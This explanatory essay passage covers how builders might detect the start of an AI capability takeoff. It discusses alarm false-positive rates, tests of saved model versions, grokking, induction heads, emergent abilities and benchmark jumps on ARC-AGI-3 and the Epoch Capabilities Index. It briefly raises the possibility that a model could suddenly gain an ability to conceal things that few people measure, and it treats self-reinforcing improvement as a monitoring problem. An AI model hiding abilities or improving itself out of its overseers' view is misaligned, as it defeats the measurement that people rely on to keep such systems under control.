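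Reducing false alarms would help much more than making the alarm more sensitive. Even if the alarm caught every takeoff, the chance that a given alarm signalled a real one would rise only to 2.0 per cent. If false alarms occurred in 0.1 per cent of intervals instead of 5 per cent, that chance would be 47 per cent.

The builders can also run a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will be positive for 81 of the 90 real takeoffs and about 250 of the 4,995 false alarms. When both tests are positive, the chance of a takeoff is then about 25 per cent. A third such positive test would raise it to about 85 per cent. But requiring every test to be positive means missing more real takeoffs, 19 per cent with two tests and 27 per cent with three.

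Independence between the two tests is hard to achieve. If extra computing power raised the first score, it will probably raise the score on a second set of questions too. Suppose the second test wrongly confirms half of the first test's false alarms instead of 5 per cent. The chance of a takeoff after two positive results is then only 3 per cent. A second test is useful only if the likely causes of a false alarm on the first would not affect it.

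The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. If takeoffs began in 1 of every 100,000 intervals, the chance of a takeoff after two independent positive tests would still be only about 0.3 per cent. There is no record of past takeoffs from which to estimate the true rate, and people who disagree about it will reasonably interpret the same alarm differently.

A 1.8 per cent chance can still justify a pause. If a pause takes one day of work and would prevent the harm from a takeoff, it is worthwhile whenever that harm is worse than losing about 57 days of work. Almost any takeoff that people would worry about would be worse than that.

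### Tests the builders can run

If the builders of an AI system saved a copy from before the rise, they can run the old and new versions side by side many times, without waiting months for new data as people who study wine sales or traffic accidents often have to. They should keep the new version from modifying itself during these tests, so that every run measures the same system.

The builders can first test the new version under the old conditions, with the same computing time, tools and kinds of input as before. If its score falls from 120 back to 100, the better conditions caused the rise. If it stays near 120, something in the system has probably changed, although the builders may have forgotten to restore some other condition. A fall to 110 suggests that the better conditions and a change in the system both contributed.

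Shadish and colleagues give an example from mental health care. In October 1989, a psychiatrist joined a mobile crisis team, and admissions to the state hospital fell. When the psychiatrist's work with the team ended six months later, admissions rose again. Admissions to a local private hospital didn't change at either time, so a general trend probably wasn't the cause.

This test works only if the effect ends when its cause does. Suppose a system has extra computing power for two weeks and uses it to learn a better way of proving theorems. When the extra power is removed, the system will keep what it learned and its score will stay high. The builders may then wrongly conclude that the extra power had nothing to do with the rise.

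Researchers can get a clearer result by switching a condition, such as extra computing power, on and off at random. They could divide a set of runs into ten blocks and randomly choose five to have the extra computing power. There are 252 ways to choose five blocks out of ten, so if computing power makes no difference, the chance that those five blocks have the five highest scores is only 1 in 252.

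Running the saved copy under both sets of conditions shows whether the two causes work together. The table gives three possible sets of average scores.

| Version and conditions | Better conditions only | Better system only | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, old conditions | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Old version, new conditions | 120 | 100 | 102 |
| New version, old conditions | 100 | 120 | 101 |
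| New version, new conditions | 120 | 120 | 120 |

In the last column, the new version has learned to use computing power that the old one mostly wasted. The equation at the start of this section can't represent this because it adds capability and conditions separately. If the builders restored the old conditions, the score would fall to 101, and they might dismiss the rise as temporary. Yet the new version could improve greatly whenever it got more computers, which is one of the ways Yudkowsky thought a takeoff might begin. If the builders run each combination 50 times, with independent scores and the same standard deviation of 10, the difference between any two averages has a standard error of 2, which is small enough to distinguish these three cases easily.

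Next, the builders can give both versions fresh tasks. Some should be of the same kind and difficulty as before, and others should be quite different. If the new version does no better than the old one on fresh tasks of the same kind, it may have benefited from easier questions or remembered particular answers. If it does better on those but not on other kinds of task, the gain is real but narrow. A gain on many kinds of task is stronger evidence of a general improvement, although a shared condition such as longer computing time could also cause it. (The software that supplies a model's tools and memory can have the same effect in real tests.)

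The tests should also include tasks that the suspected cause should not affect. When Cincinnati's telephone company began charging 20 cents for each local directory inquiry in 1974, the number of local inquiries fell sharply, but the number of long-distance inquiries, which the charge didn't cover, stayed the same. If the builders think a system has learned more about plants, its score on plant questions should rise and its score on arithmetic should stay the same. If both rise equally, the explanation is probably wrong.

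To check retention, the builders restart the new version, clear any temporary memory and test it again after a week. If the improvement disappears at once, it probably depended on something in temporary memory, such as notes about the current task. If it remains, it is more likely to be a lasting jump. But as the wine sales in Iowa show, even a rise that lasts for years may be temporary, so the builders should also try to find out what is sustaining it.

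An improvement can also fade for reasons that have little to do with how it began. Britain introduced breath tests for drivers in 1967, and serious accidents on weekend nights fell sharply, then partly returned. H. Laurence Ross, who studied the change, concluded that courts had increasingly let drivers who failed the test go unpunished. Similarly, an AI system might lose a skill because somebody deleted a file it relied on, and its builders would be wrong to conclude that the skill had never been real.

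All of these tests could show a large, general and lasting improvement without showing that a takeoff has begun. To judge that, the builders need to know whether earlier gains make later ones come faster. Suppose they let the system keep improving for a limited time, with the same computing power and no extra help from people. If successive gains of 10 points take 8, 16 and 32 days, it is probably running out of improvements. If they take 8 days each, the system is improving steadily on this measure. If they take 8, 4 and 2 days, earlier gains may be speeding up later ones, but the test will also have let the system gain another 30 points in two weeks.

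A safer test is to give the old and new versions the same separate program to improve, with the same time and computing power, and to check every change they propose. Neither version can modify itself during the test. If the two do equally well, the gain probably hasn't made the system better at this kind of improvement. If the new version finds twice as many useful changes, at least one gain has made further gains easier. The new version may still run out of changes quickly, as an optimizing compiler does, so the builders would have to repeat the test after each round of improvement.

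## Sudden learning inside a single model

Neural networks sometimes make sudden, lasting gains in ability during training. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. People choose a training procedure, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a penalty for wrong answers (here, usually the logarithmic penalty used earlier to score predictions). The network can't change the procedure, the data or its own size, so recursive self-improvement can't explain these gains.

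### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described an extreme case in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to divide numbers modulo 97. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, as the hours on a clock do after 12. The researchers used half of the full division table's roughly 9,300 entries for training and the other half for testing. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data marked 5 as the number between 4 and 6.

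Within 1,000 steps the network answered nearly all the training questions correctly, but it had only memorised them. It did very poorly on the test questions until about step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get almost all of them right. The researchers called this late success grokking.

The rise looks more sudden on their graph than it was, because the time axis is logarithmic. Getting from the first signs of success to near-perfect accuracy took the network up to nine times as long as reaching those first signs.

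The wait was much longer when the network had less data. In a similar task about rearranging five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, each percentage point less data made the typical wait 40 to 50 per cent longer, so five points less would make it five to eight times as long. With plenty of data, the training and test scores rose more or less together. Weight decay, a setting that continually pulls the weights towards zero, more than halved the data the network needed.

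For some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never got beyond memorising within the 100,000-step limit, even when it was trained on 95 per cent of the table. The test score would have looked flat in this case too, so nobody could have told from it whether a jump was coming.

### Beneath the flat line

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines the internal workings of a network as it grokked. The network learned addition modulo 113 from about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its test accuracy rose sharply after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data.

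They found that the finished network adds numbers by rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 positions. To add a and b, the network turns the dial by a and then by b. It uses five such dials, which turn at different speeds. On the first, each unit is 14/113 of a full turn, and on the second it is 35/113. For every possible answer c, the network calculates a wave for each dial:

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

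Here k is the dial's speed, such as 14 or 35. The wave equals 1 when c is the right answer. A single dial isn't enough, because an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the dial with speed 14, though it scores −0.99 on the dial with speed 35. When the network adds up all five waves, the right answer gets the highest total.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at any point in training. For the *restricted loss*, they removed everything from the network's output except the waves at the five speeds, so a low value means the rotation method works by itself. For the *excluded loss*, they removed only those waves and measured the loss on the training questions, so a low value means the network can still answer from memory.

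| Epochs | Ordinary scores | Internal measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay flat | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | Restricted loss keeps falling, weights shrink sharply |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with a method that works for any pair of numbers, but neither of its ordinary scores changed. Weight decay seems to have driven this replacement, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than thousands of memorised answers do. The test loss dropped only when the network discarded the memorised answers, after it had learned the method.

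This is strong evidence that a sudden rise can have a gradual cause, but these measures could not have given advance warning of the jump. Calculating them required the five speeds, which the researchers found by studying the finished network. They also had no way to predict when the jump would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, reports that researchers usually work out a mechanism at the end of training, then measure it in copies saved earlier.

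The review also describes an explanation by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one and weight decay favours whichever fits the training data with smaller weights. From this they correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has grokked returns to memorising when it is trained further on too little data. So even a gain produced by a real internal mechanism may last only while training conditions favour that mechanism.

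Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Since linear regression can produce a long plateau followed by sudden success, we can infer very little from this pattern about how intelligent a system is becoming.

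### Induction heads

Language models also show a well-documented jump. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Transformers do this partly with attention heads, which select which earlier tokens to take information from. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "ley" followed "Durs" earlier in a text, an induction head makes "ley" more likely when "Durs" appears again. It works with another head in an earlier layer, which records at each token what the previous token was.

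The researchers measured in-context learning, which is how much better a model predicts as it gets further into a text, by comparing its loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit of loss). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same period, which for large models was perhaps the first 1 or 2 per cent of training. The change caused a visible bump in the otherwise smooth overall loss curve.

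To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, the researchers altered the models. One-layer networks normally can't form induction heads, because the two heads involved have to be in different layers, and these networks never improved suddenly. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use information about the previous token, one-layer networks did improve suddenly, and deeper ones did so earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models that had only attention layers removed almost all of their in-context learning.

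The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers had no such removal tests for them and sometimes had only 15 saved copies from all of training. Another change, such as learning to combine layers, might have made both the heads and the improvement possible.

The jump also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice and then by "Potter". After the jump, the models gave "Potter" a lower probability because they predicted that the pattern would continue.

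Of all the jumps described here, this one most resembles the start of a self-feeding process, because what the model gains is a way of learning. It can now pick up a new pattern from the text in front of it. But this doesn't change the procedure that adjusts its weights, and the in-context score levelled off instead of rising faster and faster. (The researchers cautioned that the mechanisms behind a constant score might still be changing, since predictions at the 50th token were improving too.)

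### Emergent abilities

A separate dispute concerned jumps between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, but performance jumped in the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much training computation before its performance jumped.

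Another example was deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion weights without the major changes they proposed.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

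| Accuracy per token | Whole answer correct | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

As accuracy per token improves from 0.5 to 0.8, the model makes three fewer errors per answer and its score rises by 11 percentage points. From 0.8 to 0.95, it makes only 1.5 fewer errors, but its score rises by 49 points. The test also does not detect early progress, because a model with an accuracy of 0.5 per token will probably score zero on 100 questions, just like a model that knows nothing about the subject.

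Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, and the way they cluster can greatly change the score. With an average per-token accuracy of 0.9, a model that makes one mistake in every answer scores 0, while a model that gets every token wrong in a tenth of its answers and every token right in the rest scores 90 per cent. The formula explains why a sharp curve can appear, but doesn't give its exact shape.

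The researchers then rescored the same GPT-3 answers to arithmetic questions by the number of wrong digits, and the sharp rises became smooth. When they used many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original all-or-nothing rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. With two options, the second rule changes the score from 0 to 1 when that probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

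Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that bigger models do better, but that there was no evidence of the whole being greater than the sum of its parts. That may be too reassuring, because a model's usefulness can jump even if its capability improves gradually. If someone asks a model for a ten-digit telephone number, an answer with nine correct digits is almost useless, so the exact-match score measures the model's usefulness better than the number of wrong digits does.

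### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because many emergent abilities appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category.

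Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models and compared their test scores with their pre-training loss, which is their average error in predicting ordinary text. On eight of twelve question sets, performance improved smoothly from the start. The other four were two sets of school and professional exam questions and two sets of mathematical word problems. On these, models of all sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability the models gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually, and found the same threshold.

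The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but they noted that this needn't mean the models were learning any answers. With four options, a model that gives 100 per cent to one at random has an average penalty of 1.5 (if the score adds up the errors for all four). If it learns to give each option 25 per cent, its penalty falls to 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer.

This is good evidence that the scoring rule doesn't explain every threshold. But performance on these tests rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the threshold was a change in slope rather than a jump to a new level. The models might also have stored some of the answers earlier but been unable to use the multiple-choice format.

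*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why performance can seem to jump between model sizes. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, but its performance depends partly on its random starting weights. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some models did well and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose fairly steadily with size.

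Suppose a model's chance of learning an ability is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five increasing sizes. A team that trains one model of each size might get three failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability requires the fourth size. Another team might first succeed at the second size. Both would see a jump even though the probability rose steadily. Zhao and colleagues still found two separate groups of models when they replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, so scoring doesn't explain the difference between successful and failed models.

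They got a similar result with Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They randomised part of a model that has 0.5 billion weights, then continued training it on a mixture of news and examination questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent examination questions, nearly every model scored close to zero. With 10 per cent, the models split into a group near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above that level. Most of this jump therefore came from learning to give a valid multiple-choice answer. A model that scores zero because its answers are in the wrong format may have as much knowledge of the subjects tested as one that scores 25 per cent.

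Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such jumps within individual training runs. They used Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, and studied ten runs for each of five model sizes. In one task, the model is given the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to predict 9. The probability it gave to 9 stayed very low for a long time, then rose abruptly between two copies saved 1,000 steps apart, in a run of 143,000 steps. The jump came at different times in different runs. It occurred in all twenty runs of the two largest sizes, but never in some runs of the smaller sizes. Larger models generally made the jump earlier.

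At the same time, the models learned where to direct their attention. The researchers took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy had lacked the right attention patterns. However, the researchers chose the 16 heads with the biggest effect and usually measured one prompt at a time. The jump would be less sharp if averaged over many prompts, because the model learns to answer different prompts at slightly different times.

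The researchers used an artificial task that shows why learning can be abrupt even with a smooth score. The model is given 16 random bits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict 16 more. Each new bit depends on three particular bits in the first set. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that has found only two of the three still has a 50 per cent chance of being right, because the third could reverse the answer, so being nearly right doesn't improve its score under any scoring rule. In training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found all three bits for one of its predictions. When the researchers added the correct attention pattern, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

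### Forecasting a jump

Developers can forecast a model's pre-training loss quite well from its size and the amount of data. Forecasting a particular ability has been much harder, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) discusses. One approach is to work out how training time depends on the task. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text it has to search, so doubling the length makes that time about four times as long.

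Runs that use the same settings still differ in when an ability appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict these differences from the attention head that records the previous token, which an induction head depends on. He trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting point. They learned to copy repeated sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head reached a set strength a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, and runs where it appeared earlier almost always learned to copy earlier. An alarm based on the training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs learned to copy, but gave a median warning of only 50 steps.

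Howe then tested his rule, unchanged, on new runs. The rule was that copying would begin between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. It held in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, more than doubled the gap between alarm and copying. Howe found that a ratio worked better, with copying beginning at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, copying should begin at about step 5,950.

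He also tried to cause false alarms. He designed a language in which recording the previous token was useful for another reason, then prevented ten models from learning to copy. The alarm went off in all ten. When he also required early signs of copying in the model's output, there were no false alarms in these runs. This is encouraging, but even if the true false-alarm rate were 26 per cent, ten runs would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

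The work is a single-author preprint on small models and an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood. If it holds up, it improves on the work of Nanda and colleagues because the warning comes before the jump. The method would not help with a new ability, since nobody would know which component to watch.

### Could such a jump start a takeoff?

None of these jumps was self-reinforcing. After a network groks division, the training procedure works just as it did before, and once the network gets every answer right, it can't improve further on that task. These gains usually last, so a team can't treat a lasting rise as a sign of takeoff.

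The results bear on the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano distinguishes what a process selects for, which tends to change smoothly, from everything else, which can change abruptly. Language models fit this distinction, because training directly reduces the loss, which mostly falls smoothly, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. Concealment could be one of these abilities, and few people may be measuring it.

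Yudkowsky's argument depends on a threshold in general ability, but most of the thresholds here are for narrow skills, such as copying a sequence or adding on a dial. The threshold that Du and colleagues found comes closest, because it occurs at the same loss for mathematics and for examinations in many subjects. Even there, performance rose gradually after the threshold.

A jump could still help start a takeoff if the new ability was useful for AI research and developers gave the model that work. The feedback would come through training the next model, so it would take at least as long as that training. To compare how well the model improves programs before and after the jump, a team would need to save and test copies often enough to find the jump. In the Pythia runs, a team that tested only every 10,000 steps couldn't have told a jump within 1,000 steps from a steady rise over 10,000.

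## Why one benchmark can jump while overall progress stays on trend

A single network can learn a skill quite suddenly during training. Scores can also jump between successive models, which companies train separately and release months apart. The best score on a test called ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 per cent in March 2026, 30.16 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. Over the same six months, an index that combines dozens of tests rose at about its usual pace.

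### From almost nothing to most of the marks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal by trial and error. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, so general knowledge is of little help. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

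Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score in March. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a new record in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set another in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize compares models using what it now calls its Standard harness. A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it writes.

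The March score isn't perfectly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced new instructions that more explicitly invite the model to carry notes from turn to turn. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5 per cent with the new instructions, so they can't explain much of the rise to 30.16 per cent.

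Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, rose even further. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had reached 97.6 per cent, up from a best score of about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI gives Astra's score as 98 per cent.

These scores come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Suppose errors had made 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right. A score of 5 per cent on the whole set would then equal about 9 per cent on the sound problems. The corrections might therefore account for a few points of the rise, but not for ninety points.

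ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule makes progress look more sudden. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model took, then squares the result. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1 per cent for that level, not 10. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. The table tracks an imaginary model that improves a little at each stage.

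| Levels completed | Actions compared with the human baseline | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 0.4% |
| 2 | 3 times as many | 2% |
| 3 | Twice as many | 10% |
| 4 | 1.5 times as many | 30% |
| 5 | The same | 100% |

The rule is probably not the main cause of the jump, though. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people. The finding suggests that most of the rise came from models figuring out more games, and figuring out a game may be close to all-or-nothing.

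### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. For example, the newsletter Understanding AI notes that the question set Humanity's Last Exam is clearly harder than another, MMLU, but that there is no obvious way to say how much harder. Models also reach nearly full marks on a test within a few years, after which the test can't distinguish good models from better ones.

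Epoch AI tries to get around this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it launched with nearly 40 benchmarks. The index doesn't simply average the scores, since few models take every test. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have answered different questions. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains, this puts models and tests on a single scale. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is:

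score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A program finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

The next table shows expected scores on two imaginary tests of the same difficulty, 165. One is steep (a = 0.5) and the other gradual (a = 0.1).

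| Capability | Steep test | Gradual test |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | 0.7% | 27% |
| 160 | 8% | 38% |
| 165 | 50% | 50% |
| 170 | 92% | 62% |
| 175 | 99% | 73% |

If capability rises by 14 points a year, moving from one row to the next takes a little over four months. On the steep test, models seem to make almost no progress for the first four months, then go from 8 to 92 per cent in under nine months. On the index, the same models form a straight line. Both are accurate, because the test records whether models can pass it, while the index estimates how far they have moved along the whole scale.

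### A faster but steady pace

The real index did speed up once. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it cautions that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change came around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI later found that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, at 14 points a year, since those models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

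Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, and the best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines with different slopes, which is a change in the rate of progress rather than a sudden step. But a method that looks for one breakpoint tends to describe any acceleration as a change on a particular date, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations may be more continuous.

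The table compares the index with ARC-AGI-3 scores for models from 2026. The scores for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Epoch AI's September figure for Astra is 167.

| Model | Release | ECI | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 155.9 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
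| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the ARC-AGI-3 score rose sixtyfold while the index rose by 6.6 points. At 14 points a year, a 6.6-point rise should take 5.7 months, and Anthropic released the two models 5.6 months apart. The index rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or about 16 points a year. The index alone shows little unusual in 2026, but ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do.

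### What the index can hide

If Opus 5 made a real advance in handling unfamiliar problems, the ECI barely reflected it. In the table, Opus 5 is half a point from GPT-5.6 Sol on the ECI, but it scored almost four times as high on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder also reported that Opus 5 translated the benchmark's games into algebraic notation, which researchers had not seen a model do before.

An ability that only one or two of 40 tests measure will have little influence on the total. If those tests had equal weight in a simple average, one of them could go from 0 to 100 per cent and add only 2.5 points. The ECI isn't a simple average, but its method can fit a sudden rise in scores on one test by giving that test a high value of *a*. This treats the jump as a feature of the test instead of a break in the models' progress.

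The index is also imprecise. Its 90 per cent interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.9 to 164.7, a range equal to about five months of progress at the usual rate, so a jump worth two months would be impossible to identify from one model. The set of tests changes too. In July, Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that it would add seven more benchmarks to the index.

The growth rate of a total can also rise when the growth rates of its parts do not. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Even if both companies kept growing at those rates, growth in the total would speed up because Anthropic would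 make up a growing share of it.

A newer result casts some doubt on the steady pace itself. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November 2026. Anthropic has its own version of the ECI, based on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. On that version, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. (METR thought that the use of AI in research explained most of the increase.)

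The difference seems to come largely from models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi wrote that he thought these models ruled out a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate, a reading that the public models alone would allow. METR was more cautious. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

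If METR is right, a public index can stay on trend for months after progress inside a company has sped up. The index can include only models that outsiders can test, and a company may finish training a model long before releasing it.

A single score can also rise while a model gets worse in ways the score doesn't measure. In December 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi wrote in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's impression, but a model that improved on hard reasoning tests and became more awkward to work with could easily score higher on an index of tests.

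### Two harnesses on the same day

A large change in one model's score may come entirely from how the model was tested. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two sets of results for it. The Standard harness gives Astra only the notes it has chosen to keep from earlier turns. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and shortens long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The table shows Astra's scores at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before acting.

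| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. With the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, which is odd if the score reflects only its ability to solve the games.

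ARC Prize reports both results because the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter is closer to how people would use Astra. The adapter is also arguably fairer, because a test that discards the player's reasoning after every turn partly measures how well the player takes notes, and a person who plays a game for 20 minutes remembers why she made her earlier moves.

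Comparing scores from different harnesses creates a false jump. Many reports set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7. Sol would also have done better with more memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar change in July, two months before Astra. In one game, the change allowed Sol to solve all six levels, although no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

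A harness designed for particular games can contain its designers' solutions. In ARC Prize's early tests, one such harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Keeping a model's reasoning between turns is a much more general method, so Astra's score with the adapter is probably some evidence of its ability on other long tasks.

### Time horizons

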